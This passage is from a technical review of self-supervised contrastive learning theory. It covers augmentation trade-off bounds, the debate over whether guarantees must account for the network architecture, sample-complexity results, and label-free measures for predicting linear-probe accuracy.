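Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, put both benefits and costs of augmentation into the bound itself. They consider two distances between representations. The gap measures how far a random view of one image is from the closest view of another image of the same class. The width is the largest distance between two views of one image. Writing $a(\bar x)$ for a random view of $\bar x$, the averages are

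$$\text{gap}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x,\bar x'}\,\mathbb{E}_a\min_{a'}\|f(a(\bar x))-f(a'(\bar x'))\|,\qquad \text{width}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\max_{a,a'}\|f(a(\bar x))-f(a'(\bar x))\|$$

For $M$ negatives, the mean classifier's cross-entropy on unaltered images is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\tau_M}\Big(L_{\text{InfoNCE}}(f)-\tau_M\,\mathbb{E}\log(1+\text{Col})+\text{gap}(f)+5\,\text{width}(f)\Big)$$

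where $\tau_M$ and Col describe class collisions as before. The factor 5 drops to 1 if the representation of each unaltered image equals the average over its views.

Stronger augmentation tends to reduce the gap and increase the width, so an intermediate strength is best. The bound doesn't require chains of images, or two images to share exactly the same view, which Cui and colleagues consider unlikely for real photographs.

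They explain the trade-off for crops by dividing an image into areas such as wheels, windscreen and background. A small crop often falls within one area, so another image of the class may contain a close match. But two small crops of one image may show entirely different areas, which increases the width. Colour changes help match crops from the same area, but they can't match a crop that mixes several areas, which may be why they work poorly alone. The SimCLR paper reported 56.3% accuracy for crops with colour changes and 18.8% for colour changes only.

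The same example shows a weakness in the bound. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel crop reduces the gap within each class but also links the two classes. Neither distance involves images of other classes, so any harm from this link must appear in the contrastive loss.

The factor $1/(1-\tau_M)$ also makes the bound numerically useless. Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR with batches of 1,024 images, which gives each pair 2,046 negatives. With that many negatives and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the factor is about 850 million. They note that treating negatives differently could replace this part of the bound without affecting the two distances.

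Their experiments test the trade-off more directly. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they varied crop size and the probability of a colour change, and estimated both distances from two views per image. Stronger augmentation reduced the gap and increased the width, both in pixels and in the representation, and this pattern held throughout training. The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances had the highest linear-probe accuracy. This is good evidence for the trade-off, though two views per image are too few to measure the true extremes, and computing the gap requires labels.

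### Do good augmentations have to look natural?

Libo Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that augmentations needn't resemble the data or even be diverse. They start with a desired representation and derive an augmentation that produces it. By contrast, much of the theory suggests that augmentations should mimic natural variation that leaves the class unchanged.

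The encoders are kernel models, which compute linear functions of a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. A target with $d$ outputs uses only $d$ directions in this feature space. For VICReg and the spectral contrastive loss, the augmentation leaves an example unchanged half the time and otherwise projects its features onto those $d$ directions, deleting everything else.

This works because aligning an example with its projection prevents the encoder from using anything the projection deletes. The rest of the loss requires $d$ independent outputs, which can then come only from the target's $d$ directions. The minimiser with the smallest weights therefore matches the target on the training data up to an invertible linear map and a shift, which a linear probe can undo. Barlow Twins needs a different augmentation, which Libo Feigin and colleagues obtain by solving a matrix equation.

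To see what such augmentations look like, they converted the projected features of handwritten digits back into approximate pictures, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the target. The pictures looked unlike the original digits and differed visibly between kernels. In experiments with VICReg on three image datasets, the learned representations were an average distance of 0.14 to 0.7 from the target, compared with 120 for random representations.

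The result proves that useful augmentations can look unnatural, but it doesn't show how to find them, because the construction requires the target representation in advance. The construction would also reproduce a useless target equally well. For neural networks, the target is still a minimum of the loss, but training might find a different minimum.

Libo Feigin and colleagues also cite evidence from ordinary training. With enough data, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) learned state-of-the-art representations using cropping as the only augmentation. This fits the idea that larger datasets need less augmentation to link their images. It also suggests that the poor results from cropping alone on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger datasets.

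Natural-looking changes can also be harmful. Cropping a brain scan may remove a tumour, which changes the diagnosis, whereas cropping a photograph usually leaves its main object recognisable. In *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026) therefore choose augmentations according to how an instrument forms its images. They keep a change only if it corresponds to a symmetry of the measurement or to real variation in the instrument, such as noise.

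They compared this selection with standard photographic augmentations on electron-microscope images. Five methods each trained on 10,000 unlabelled images, and the test was to recognise ten kinds of material or structure, such as nanowires and powders. The table gives accuracy for a linear probe and for fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network with labels:

| Method | Probe, photographic | Probe, physics-aligned | Fine-tuned, photographic | Fine-tuned, physics-aligned |
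|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.0% | 43.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| I-JEPA | 41.1% | 41.0% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| MAE | 57.0% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 79.1% |
| SimCLR | 72.5% | 73.1% | 89.7% | 89.4% |
| VICRegL (a variant of VICReg) | 76.2% | 77.2% | 69.8% | 73.4% |

The choice of augmentation hardly affected linear-probe accuracy. The large gains for DINOv2 and MAE appeared only after fine-tuning, so they aren't evidence that the frozen representations preserved more linearly readable class information.

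The gains were clearer for crystal orientation, a label that a flip directly changes. Kazimi and Sandfeld trained networks without flips on simulated electron-diffraction patterns, then fine-tuned them to predict the orientation. DINOv2's average error fell from 9.85° to 5.60°. But the physics-aligned selection of augmentations also added noise and other distortions, so removing flips may account for only part of the improvement.

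Adding vertical flips to the photographic set of augmentations for DINOv2 reduced fine-tuned accuracy on the material images from 66.7% to 31.3%, far below the 66.6% of a network trained from scratch. A training failure seems the more plausible cause, since DINOv2's representations had nearly collapsed even without vertical flips. Loss of class information is unlikely, because a flip deletes nothing from an image and fine-tuning could relearn whatever the encoder had ignored.

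The effect of 90° rotations depended on the other augmentations. Adding them to the photographic set reduced accuracy to 57.8%, but adding them to a set without horizontal flips or solarisation (which inverts bright pixels) increased it from 76.7% to 80.4%. With solarisation put back, accuracy was 72.8%.

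## Do the guarantees hold whatever network is trained?

Most of the bounds so far give a convolutional network and a transformer the same guarantee if both reach the same loss on the same views. Saunshi and colleagues argue that such a bound is vacuous when views of different images rarely coincide.

### The case against ignoring the network

Their argument uses the shuffled encoder described earlier, which has no higher loss but close to chance accuracy. A bound that depends only on the loss, the augmentation and the dimension $d$ must also hold for the shuffled encoder. For two equally common classes and $N$ images that share no views, such a bound on the error is therefore close to one half when $N$ is much larger than $d$, even for an encoder that separates the classes perfectly.

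For representations of length 1, the proof also requires the augmentation to choose its settings, such as the crop location and colour shift, in the same way for every image. A view of the cat photograph can then take the position of the lorry view with the same settings. Common augmentations roughly satisfy this condition.

To find out how often real views coincide, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in one class a view came from. It was correct on more than 99.5% of new views, even with all of SimCLR's augmentations. They also prove that if some classifier can identify the source image with error at most $\tau$, the eigenvalue gap $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ in the graph bound is at most $2\tau/(1-d/N)$. For $\tau=0.005$ and a small $d$, that is about 0.01. The explicit bound of HaoChen and colleagues is then at least $408\alpha$, so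 for two classes it beats guessing only if fewer than about 0.12% of views have labels that can't be recovered from them.

However, the test covers only 5,000 images, while the graph bound applies to the whole distribution. Suppose a class has a billion possible images, in groups of 100 near-duplicates that share all their views. Nobody could tell which of the 100 a view came from, but a random sample of 5,000 images would contain only about one pair from the same group, so a classifier could still identify the source image almost every time. The test therefore can't rule out heavy overlap in the population. Overlap within such small groups wouldn't make the bound useful, though, because the class would still consist of ten million unconnected groups, far more than the representation has dimensions.

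### Similar loss, different accuracy

The more direct evidence comes from training different networks on the same views. Saunshi and colleagues compared three on CIFAR-10: a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The transformer divides the image into patches and relates them by attention, while the MLP-Mixer processes patches with fully connected layers. They measured both the contrastive loss and the accuracy on unseen data, so overfitting doesn't explain the differences between the networks.

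With all of SimCLR's augmentations, a ResNet, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer had very similar accuracy at the same loss. When Saunshi and colleagues removed random crops, or both crops and flips, accuracy at the same loss differed more between the networks. They then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image. These pixels survive augmentation and identify the original image, so no two images share a view. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and still classified well.

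Even under full augmentation, where different networks gave similar results, a small loss doesn't guarantee good accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues added an adversarial term to the training, slightly altered the ResNet, and found encoders with a small loss but poor accuracy under those same augmentations. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce such encoders, and the loss alone can't explain why.

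Results on text were similar. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, a model that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation tried, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss than the other models. A transformer failed when 30% of the words were dropped from each view. When each view was one half of the article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed, yet both did well once the full article was also allowed as a view. Overlap is a poor explanation for this improvement because, as Saunshi and colleagues point out, adding the unaltered text can only make shared views rarer.

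In *Contrastive Learning Relies More on Spatial Inductive Bias than Supervised Learning*, Zhong et al. (2023) shuffled image patches to destroy the images' spatial structure. Contrastive learning depended on that structure much more than supervised learning did, for every algorithm and network they tried. Shuffling also changes what two crops have in common, so the network's preference for spatial patterns may not account for the whole difference.

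### Counting only the clusters a network can separate

A preference of this kind, built into the architecture or the training, is called an inductive bias. Saunshi and colleagues already had a bound that includes it for linear encoders. In their example, the inputs are lists of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the augmentation keeps the first $s$ entries and shrinks the rest by a random factor. For a linear encoder, the kept entries have a correlation of 1 across views, while each shrunken entry has a correlation of only 0.75 because the factor varies. An unrestricted encoder can take signs, which the factor never changes, so a huge number of its possible functions are perfectly stable and nothing favors the useful ones. If the label is one of the kept entries, the error of a linear encoder with at least $s$ outputs is at most $32s$ times the amount by which its spectral loss exceeds the lowest loss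 of any linear encoder.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend this idea to other networks. They divide the views into $m$ sets, $S_1,\dots,S_m$, and let $\mathcal F$ be the set of encoders that the network can represent. For a function $g$ on one of the sets, they define

$$Q_S(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]}$$

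where $(x,x^+)$ is a positive pair within $S$, and $x$ and $x'$ in the denominator are two independent views from $S$. A value near 0 means that $g$ splits $S$ into parts that few pairs cross. The sets are minimal implementable clusters if they meet these conditions:

- A positive pair falls into two different sets with probability at most $\alpha$.
- Some encoder in $\mathcal F$ has one output per set, equal to exactly 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere.
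- Every linear function $g$ of every encoder in $\mathcal F$ has $Q_{S_i}(g)\ge\beta$ on every set.

The last condition replaces the requirement that each cluster be well connected. A cluster may now consist of many unconnected pieces, as long as the network can't separate them.

The encoder minimises the alignment loss plus $\lambda\|C-I\|^2$, which is the spectral loss up to a constant when $\lambda=1$. If $\lambda>\alpha/P_{\min}$, the dimension is exactly $m$ and the label is the same throughout each set, Theorem 3.6 bounds the squared error of the best linear prediction by

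$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}$$

where $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the probabilities of the smallest and largest sets. (A technical condition also lets the network rescale its outputs.) With ten equal sets, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the squared error is at most 0.0101. A wrong class costs at least 0.5 in squared error, so at most about 2% of views are misclassified.

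Restricting the network can greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. Consider a version of the earlier example in which the shrinking factors lie between 0.5 and 1 and are independent for each entry. If inputs have 50 entries, of which five are kept, a linear encoder with five outputs gives zero error for any label that is one of those five entries. If the encoder can be any function, some minimisers are useless for every dimension up to $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion. The five-output result uses a more general theorem in the same paper, which counts stable functions instead of clusters. Counting clusters would give a requirement of 32 dimensions for the linear encoder.

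More expressive networks need more dimensions but work for more kinds of label. A one-layer ReLU network, which sets negative outputs to 0, needs 32 dimensions, and the label can then depend on the five kept entries in any way. If the five informative entries can appear anywhere in the input, a convolutional network still needs only 32 dimensions because it applies the same filters at every position, while the fully connected ReLU network can fail with fewer than 800.

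HaoChen and Ma also analyze encoders whose output can't change quickly as the input changes, like those of Huang and colleagues. Such an encoder merges unconnected clusters that lie close together, but the guarantee requires them to be very close. For ten classes in ten regions, it brings the squared error down to 0.1 only if each region's diameter is at most 0.5% of the distance between regions.

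The main weakness is that the encoder's output dimension has to equal the number of clusters or stable functions, which nobody knows for real images. A wider encoder might fill its extra outputs with the wrong features and leave out some of the right ones. HaoChen and Ma leave this case open, though it is the usual one in practice.

They did estimate how many stable outputs real networks can produce. On CIFAR-10, they trained four networks with $m$ outputs, whitened the outputs and measured the average alignment loss per output on test images:

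| Outputs ($m$) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

HaoChen and Ma take the increase with $m$ as support for their assumption that networks can't break the data into too many clusters. This is weak evidence on its own, because even an unrestricted encoder's extra outputs are at best as stable as its earlier ones, so the lowest possible average can't fall as $m$ grows.

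The source-naming test makes this more convincing. With an error of 0.5% on 5,000 images, an unrestricted encoder could have 300 uncorrelated outputs with an average loss of about 0.02 on those images. The trained networks had losses of 0.34 to 0.52 on other images. They apparently leave many available separations unused, although we can't tell whether the architecture rules them out or training didn't find them.

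### A bound for an arbitrary encoder

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, reply to the objection in the opposite way. (The first author also led the work on contextures.) Their bound holds for any encoder, with no limit on its architecture or size, and the augmentation determines the rest through a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two images:

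$$K(\bar x,\bar x')=\sum_v\frac{p(v\mid\bar x)\,p(v\mid\bar x')}{p(v)}$$

The sum runs over all views $v$, so two images are similar if they often produce the same views, and shared views count for more if they are rare. The augmentation complexity $\kappa$ is the square root of the largest value of $K(\bar x,\bar x)$. $\kappa^2$ is 1 if all images have the same distribution of views, and $N$ if there are $N$ equally likely images that share no views. In the two-bit example, with the original flip probabilities of 10% and 5%, $\kappa^2$ is 2.97, which is the sum of the four eigenvalues.

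The bound also depends on the trace gap $\tau^2$, which measures the encoder's quality. It is calculated by whitening the encoder's $d$ outputs and adding up their correlations across views. The trace gap is at most the sum of the $d+1$ largest eigenvalues minus this total. It can be less, because the definition allows fewer directions to be used if that gives a smaller difference. The trace gap is never below $\gamma_{d+1}$, and it equals $\gamma_{d+1}$ if the encoder contains the top $d$ eigenfunctions.

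Let the target $f^*$ be the average, over an image's views, of a function whose alignment loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ times its mean square, and let $B^2$ limit the mean square of $f^*$. The probe is a least-squares fit to $n$ labelled images, using representations averaged over views. For $\tau<1$, Theorem 1 states that with high probability its mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{9\tau^2(\tau+\varepsilon)B^2}{(1-\tau^2)(1-\varepsilon)}+\frac{c_0\,\kappa\,(B^2+\sigma B)}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_{d+1}}{n}}$$

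where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise and $c_0$ is an unspecified constant. The part before the plus sign limits what the encoder misses, and the rest is the cost of learning from $n$ labels.

For $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the encoder's part of the bound is 0.02 at $\tau^2=0.01$ and 0.46 at $\tau^2=0.1$. At $\gamma_{d+1}=0.9$, where the explicit graph bound could still guarantee an error below 5%, this part is above 70, although always predicting 0 has an error of at most 1. The bound is therefore informative only if nearly all the stable functions fit into the representation.

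Theorem 2 limits the trace gap of an encoder that contains the top $d$ eigenfunctions computed from $N$ unlabelled images. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$\tau^2\le\gamma_{d+1}+\left(2+\sqrt{2\log\tfrac2\delta}\right)\frac{\left(\gamma_d^{-1}+\bar\gamma_d^{-1}\sqrt{c_G}+2\right)\kappa^2d}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\bar\gamma_d$ is the $d$-th eigenvalue in the sample and $c_G$ measures how unevenly the encoder's variance is spread over directions. The eigenvalues don't have to be well separated, unlike in the finite-sample bound of HaoChen and colleagues. But the constants are large. For the two-bit example with $d=3$, $\delta=0.05$, an even spread and $\bar\gamma_d=\gamma_d$, it takes about 4.6 million images to bring the sampling term down to 0.1.

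### How large the augmentation complexity gets

Zhai and colleagues calculate the exact value of $\kappa$ for lists of $D$ random signs when the augmentation masks each entry independently with probability $p$. A masked entry contributes $p^2/p=p$ to the sum, and a visible one contributes $(1-p)^2/\frac{1-p}{2}=2(1-p)$. These add up to $2-p$ for each entry, so $\kappa^2=(2-p)^D$.

With 100 entries and half of them masked, this is about $4\times10^{17}$. Masking one continuous block of the same size gives at most about $10^{15}$, because neighbouring entries disappear together. Masking a block and also flipping a quarter of the remaining signs gives at most about $2\times10^7$, so the kind of augmentation matters as much as the amount.

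Zhai and colleagues also estimated $\kappa$ for masked sentences from Wikipedia, using a language model to measure how well a masked sentence identifies the original. Masking more words lowered the estimates of $\log\kappa^2$, but they ran into the hundreds. Because of outliers, the researchers used the 99th percentile across sentences, which gives lower estimates than the definition would. If $\log\kappa^2$ is 100, the labelling term falls below 1 only with more than $10^{43}$ labels, unless $c_0$ is tiny. The bound is therefore useless as a numerical guarantee at the measured values, though $\kappa$ can still be used to rank augmentations.

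To test that use, Zhai and colleagues trained language models with different mask ratios and fine-tuned them on two tasks. Accuracy was highest at 15% masking (86.8%) for judging whether a sentence answers a question, and at 40% (92.4%) for judging the sentiment of film reviews. On the question task, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank steadily as masking increased. On film reviews, the gap grew again beyond 40%, which they attribute to masking that removes too much information about the label. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so these results don't test a bound on linear probes.

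The result doesn't refute the objection of Saunshi and colleagues. If no two images share a view and there are more images than dimensions, $\gamma_{d+1}$ is 1. The trace gap is then at least 1 for every encoder, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The bound needs no assumption about the network only because it assumes enough overlap between the views of different images, and Saunshi and colleagues question that assumption.

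The kernel bound describes how much the augmentation can guarantee by itself, while implementable clusters describe what the network can add. Only implementable clusters could explain why the ResNet classified well despite the identifying pixels, because the augmentation guarantees nothing in that case.

### From the population to a training set

Even when there is plenty of overlap in the population, almost no images in the training sample share a view. HaoChen and colleagues say that estimating the population graph from the sample's graph would take exponentially many images, so they compare losses instead. If the loss on the sample is close to the population loss for every encoder in $\mathcal F$ at once, then the encoder with the lowest sample loss also has nearly the lowest population loss. This requires $\mathcal F$ to be limited, because an unrestricted encoder could arrange the training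 images arbitrarily.

Rademacher complexity measures how limited $\mathcal F$ is. Give each of $n$ inputs a random sign $s_j=\pm1$ and find the encoder output that matches the signs best:

$$\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F,\,i}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n s_jf_i(x_j)\right]$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the network can reproduce any pattern of signs, the complexity is 1 and more data doesn't reduce it. For linear functions whose weights and inputs have length at most 1, the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$. More generally, it often scales as $\sqrt{R/n}$, where $R$ depends on the network.

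Theorem 4.3 of HaoChen and colleagues combines the errors from the population, from $n$ unlabelled images and from $n'$ labelled ones. Up to constant factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\log d+\frac{c\,d}{\Delta^2}\left(\mathcal R_{n/2}(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\delta\right)+KC\sqrt{\frac{d}{n'}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n'}}$$

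The population term comes from Theorem 3.8. $\Delta$ is the difference between the $3d/4$-th and $d$-th eigenvalues, and $K$ is the number of classes. If the outputs are bounded, $c$ grows like $d^2$. $C$ limits the probe's weights and must be at least $2(d+1)/\gamma_d$.

For an unlabelled error of $\epsilon$, this takes about $d^6R/(\epsilon^2\Delta^4)$ images. Since $\Delta$ may be as small as $\rho^2$, the worst case grows like $1/\rho^8$, although the paper gives $1/\rho^4$. With ten classes, the theorem requires at least 42 dimensions. If $d=42$, $\Delta=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, and $R$ and the hidden constants are 1, the formula gives about $5\times10^{15}$ unlabelled images, whereas ImageNet has about 1.3 million.

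The same settings require about three billion labels. HaoChen and colleagues describe the number of labels as linear in the dimension $d$, but $C$ also grows with $d$, so the theorem as stated requires a number proportional to $K^2d^3$. These figures are far above what probes need in practice. The theorem is useful for its qualitative result that the number of labels doesn't depend on $R$, so a more complex network needs more unlabelled images but no more labels.

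HaoChen and Ma prove a similar result for restricted networks. Their labelling term depends on the sizes of the probe's weights and of the features, which usually grow with the dimension. A network that needs five dimensions instead of trillions can therefore require fewer labels as well as less unlabelled data.

### What training actually reaches

All these theorems assume that training finds an encoder with the lowest loss in $\mathcal F$. In the example with lists of signs, Saunshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network with Adam, a standard optimisation method, and got a loss of 5.039 and a probe accuracy of 74.1%. With weight decay, which keeps the weights small, the loss was 5.040 and the accuracy 89.5%. The two runs used the same architecture and data and reached almost the same loss, so the difference in accuracy came from which encoder training found. Neither run reached the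 lowest possible loss of 4.939.

Saunshi and colleagues leave explaining this choice as an open problem, as do HaoChen and Ma. There are results for small networks. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Wen and Li of gradient training in ReLU networks, which shows how suitable augmentations can separate useful sparse features from dense irrelevant ones.

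Zaliaduonis and colleagues study when the population optimum determines the representation. They assume that each image comes from a point on a hidden sphere, and that its partner's point follows a bell-shaped distribution around it that covers the whole sphere. With unlimited negatives, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE then recovers the hidden points up to a rotation or reflection. If the partner's point can fall on only part of the sphere, an encoder that distorts distances can have a strictly lower loss than any that preserves them. Under a corrected version of InfoNCE, distance-preserving encoders minimise the loss again, but so do others, so which one is learned still depends on the network.

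Zaliaduonis and colleagues' condition for recovery is that a view's partner has some chance of falling in any region of the hidden space that the data occupy. If class is one of the hidden properties, some pairs must therefore contain views from different classes, which label consistency allows only rarely. Augmentations that never change the class then violate the condition, so the theory can't explain why they work so well for classification. The researchers also predicted that architecture matters more when augmentation varies fewer properties, and their CIFAR-10 results were consistent with this. Similarly, Saunshi's three networks differed more without crops and flips.

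## Can probe accuracy be predicted without labels?

Networks with the same contrastive loss can differ widely in probe accuracy. Developers without labels still have to decide when to stop training, which augmentations to use and which encoder to download. Deciding when to stop means comparing checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during one training run, while choosing an encoder means comparing methods or architectures. A number that predicts accuracy in one of these comparisons may fail in another, so it matters what each test varied.

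### Alignment and uniformity in 523 encoders

In 2020, Wang and Isola trained 523 encoders without labels: 306 on STL-10, 64 on photographs of indoor scenes, 45 on a 100-class part of ImageNet and 108 on sentences from books. On validation data, they measured the alignment loss and a uniformity loss,

$$L_{\text{uniform}}(f)=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent inputs. This loss is 0 for a collapsed encoder and about −3.9 for an even spread in 128 dimensions.

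On STL-10, the most accurate encoders had low values of both losses. The same was true for estimating depth in the indoor scenes, and the ImageNet and sentence encoders showed a similar pattern. Wang and Isola present these results as scatter plots, so there is no single correlation to compare with later work.

The two losses also don't give a single ranking of encoders. If one encoder has better alignment and another has better uniformity, we need to know how to weight the two losses to compare them. The exact weights mattered little in training on STL-10, where accuracy stayed fairly high as long as neither loss had more than about four times the weight of the other.

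Training on these two losses alone gave slightly better results than the contrastive loss on STL-10 (81.2% against 80.5%) and on the ImageNet classes (74.6% against 72.8%). It gave worse results for sentences, with 73.8% accuracy at judging film reviews against 77.5%.

Wang and Isola varied the loss weights, temperature, batch size, output dimension, learning rate, training length and starting weights, but they list no changes in augmentation. The alignment and uniformity losses are unreliable for comparing augmentations. For example, the encoder in Proposition 6 has perfect alignment and near-perfect uniformity but chance accuracy, because its augmentation is too weak to link any images.

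### Counting confused views

Zhang and colleagues therefore try to measure whether the augmentation links images. They make several random views of every image (six in their experiments) and compare two distances for each view $x$. With $V(\bar x)$ for the sampled views of the image $\bar x$ that $x$ came from, these are

$$d_{\text{in}}(x)=\max_{x'\in V(\bar x)}\|f(x)-f(x')\|,\qquad d_{\text{out}}(x)=\min_{\bar x'\neq\bar x}\;\min_{x'\in V(\bar x')}\|f(x)-f(x')\|$$

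For a view $x$, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the distance to the farthest view of the same image, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the distance to the closest view of any other image. The view is confused if $d_{\text{out}}\le d_{\text{in}}$, meaning that some other image has a view at least as close to $x$ as one of its own image's views. The average confusion ratio (ACR) is the fraction of views that are confused.

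Even with unlimited views, ACR can be higher than the fraction of images that share a view with another image, although Zhang and colleagues state that the two are equal. Suppose one image has views at 0 and 10 on a line, and another has views at 4 and 6. The images share no view, but both views of the first image are confused, because each is closer to a view of the second image than to the other view of its own image.

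A high ACR doesn't always mean high accuracy. ACR is computed without labels, so it doesn't distinguish a crop of a dog that resembles another dog from a crop of grass that resembles a photograph of a cow. When Zhang and colleagues cropped CIFAR-10 images more aggressively, the ACR of untrained networks kept rising, but accuracy after training rose and then fell.

They found the change in ACR during training more informative. With very weak crops, it started low and quickly fell to 0. With suitable crops, it started high and fell only moderately. They combine the two values into the average relative confusion (ARC):

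$$\text{ARC}=\frac{1-\text{ACR}(f_{\text{final}})}{1-\text{ACR}(f_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $f_{\text{init}}$ is the encoder after one pass over the data and $f_{\text{final}}$ is the encoder after 200. These made-up values show how the ratio behaves:

| Augmentation | ACR at the start | ACR at the end | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 5% | 0% | 1.05 |
| Suitable | 90% | 70% | 3.0 |
| Too strong | 98% | 97% | 1.5 |

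ARC is sensitive to small changes in the initial ACR when nearly all views are confused at the start. If the initial ACR in the last row were 99% instead of 98%, ARC would double to 3.0.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced both measures, interpret a high ARC as a sign that images overlapped at first and that training then clustered each class. But a low final ACR only shows that views of one image lie closer together than views of different images. If an encoder mapped each class to its own point, the nearest-centroid classifier would make no errors. Yet both distances would be 0 for every view, so the final ACR would be 100% and ARC would be 0, the worst possible score. ARC can therefore work only because real training stops far short of this ideal, and experiments, rather than the theorem about shared views, have to show that it is useful.

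### How well ARC tracks accuracy

Zhang and colleagues first trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation at a time: crops, colour changes, greyscale, flips, blur or solarisation. ARC closely tracked linear-probe accuracy, and both were highest for crops and colour changes. As the crops became stronger, ARC rose and fell with accuracy, which ACR had not done. ARC also tracked accuracy across different strengths of colour change, and the results on ImageNet were similar.

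ARC was less reliable for the most accurate encoders. Strong augmentation can make a view of a car look more like a horse than like the other views of the car. Because ARC uses the largest and smallest distances, even one such view counts as confusion.

The generalised version, GARC, replaces the maximum and minimum with other statistics, such as the mean or median distance between a view and all views of an image. It can also use the $k$-th closest other image instead of the closest. Zhang and colleagues tested six combinations. Using the minimum for both distances, or the maximum for both, helped with the accurate encoders but missed some of the overlap under weak augmentation. The versions that used means and medians worked well over the whole range.

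They then compared GARC with two other label-free measures, the InfoNCE loss and rotation accuracy, using 12 settings for crops, 10 for colour changes and 11 for combinations of all SimCLR's augmentations. Rotation accuracy, proposed by Reed and colleagues in 2021, is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder to recognise whether an image has been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The Pearson correlation with linear-probe accuracy was 0.954 for GARC and 0.905 for rotation accuracy. If each setting produced one encoder, the usual 95% intervals are about 0.91–0.98 and 0.81–0.95, so this is only weak evidence that GARC is better.

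The InfoNCE loss was nearly useless for predicting probe accuracy here. It stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 in most cases, while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Changing the augmentation changes the contrastive task, so a lower loss may only mean that the task was easier.

These results are good evidence that GARC is useful for choosing an augmentation, but they don't show that it works for choosing between checkpoints or methods. All the encoders compared were ResNet-18 networks trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. GARC also requires the encoder from the start of training, which developers rarely publish, so it is hard to use to choose among downloaded models.

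### Measures of spread

Other measures use only the final representation. *RankMe* (2022) proposed judging self-supervised encoders by their effective rank, a measure of how many directions the representation uses, with unevenly used directions counting for less. If $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of representations and $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

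$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give a rank of 4, and one much larger than the others gives a rank close to 1. A low rank is a sign of collapse, which hurts every task. The paper concluded that the rank, computed on the training data, also predicts accuracy on other datasets.

α-ReQ, another proposal from 2022, looks at how fast the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. It fits the curve $i^{-\alpha}$ to the variances and treats an exponent near 1 as best. LiDAR (2024) uses positive pairs as well. It computes an effective rank from the differences between images, after discounting the differences between views of the same image.

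Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested seven label-free measures on 260 published vision models (209 supervised, 32 self-supervised). They fitted a linear classifier by least squares on six datasets and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between each measure and accuracy. The table includes two measures besides RankMe. Self-Cluster is the average squared inner product between normalised representations, rescaled so that 0 means they are evenly spread on the sphere and 1 means they have collapsed. Intrinsic dimension uses the distances between nearest neighbours to estimate how many numbers are needed to describe the representations locally. Lower values should be better for both, so a useful measure would correlate negatively with accuracy.

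| Dataset | RankMe, all models | RankMe, self-supervised | Self-Cluster, self-supervised | Intrinsic dimension, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.73 | −0.46 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | 0.15 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.18 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | 0.62 | −0.25 | 0.28 |

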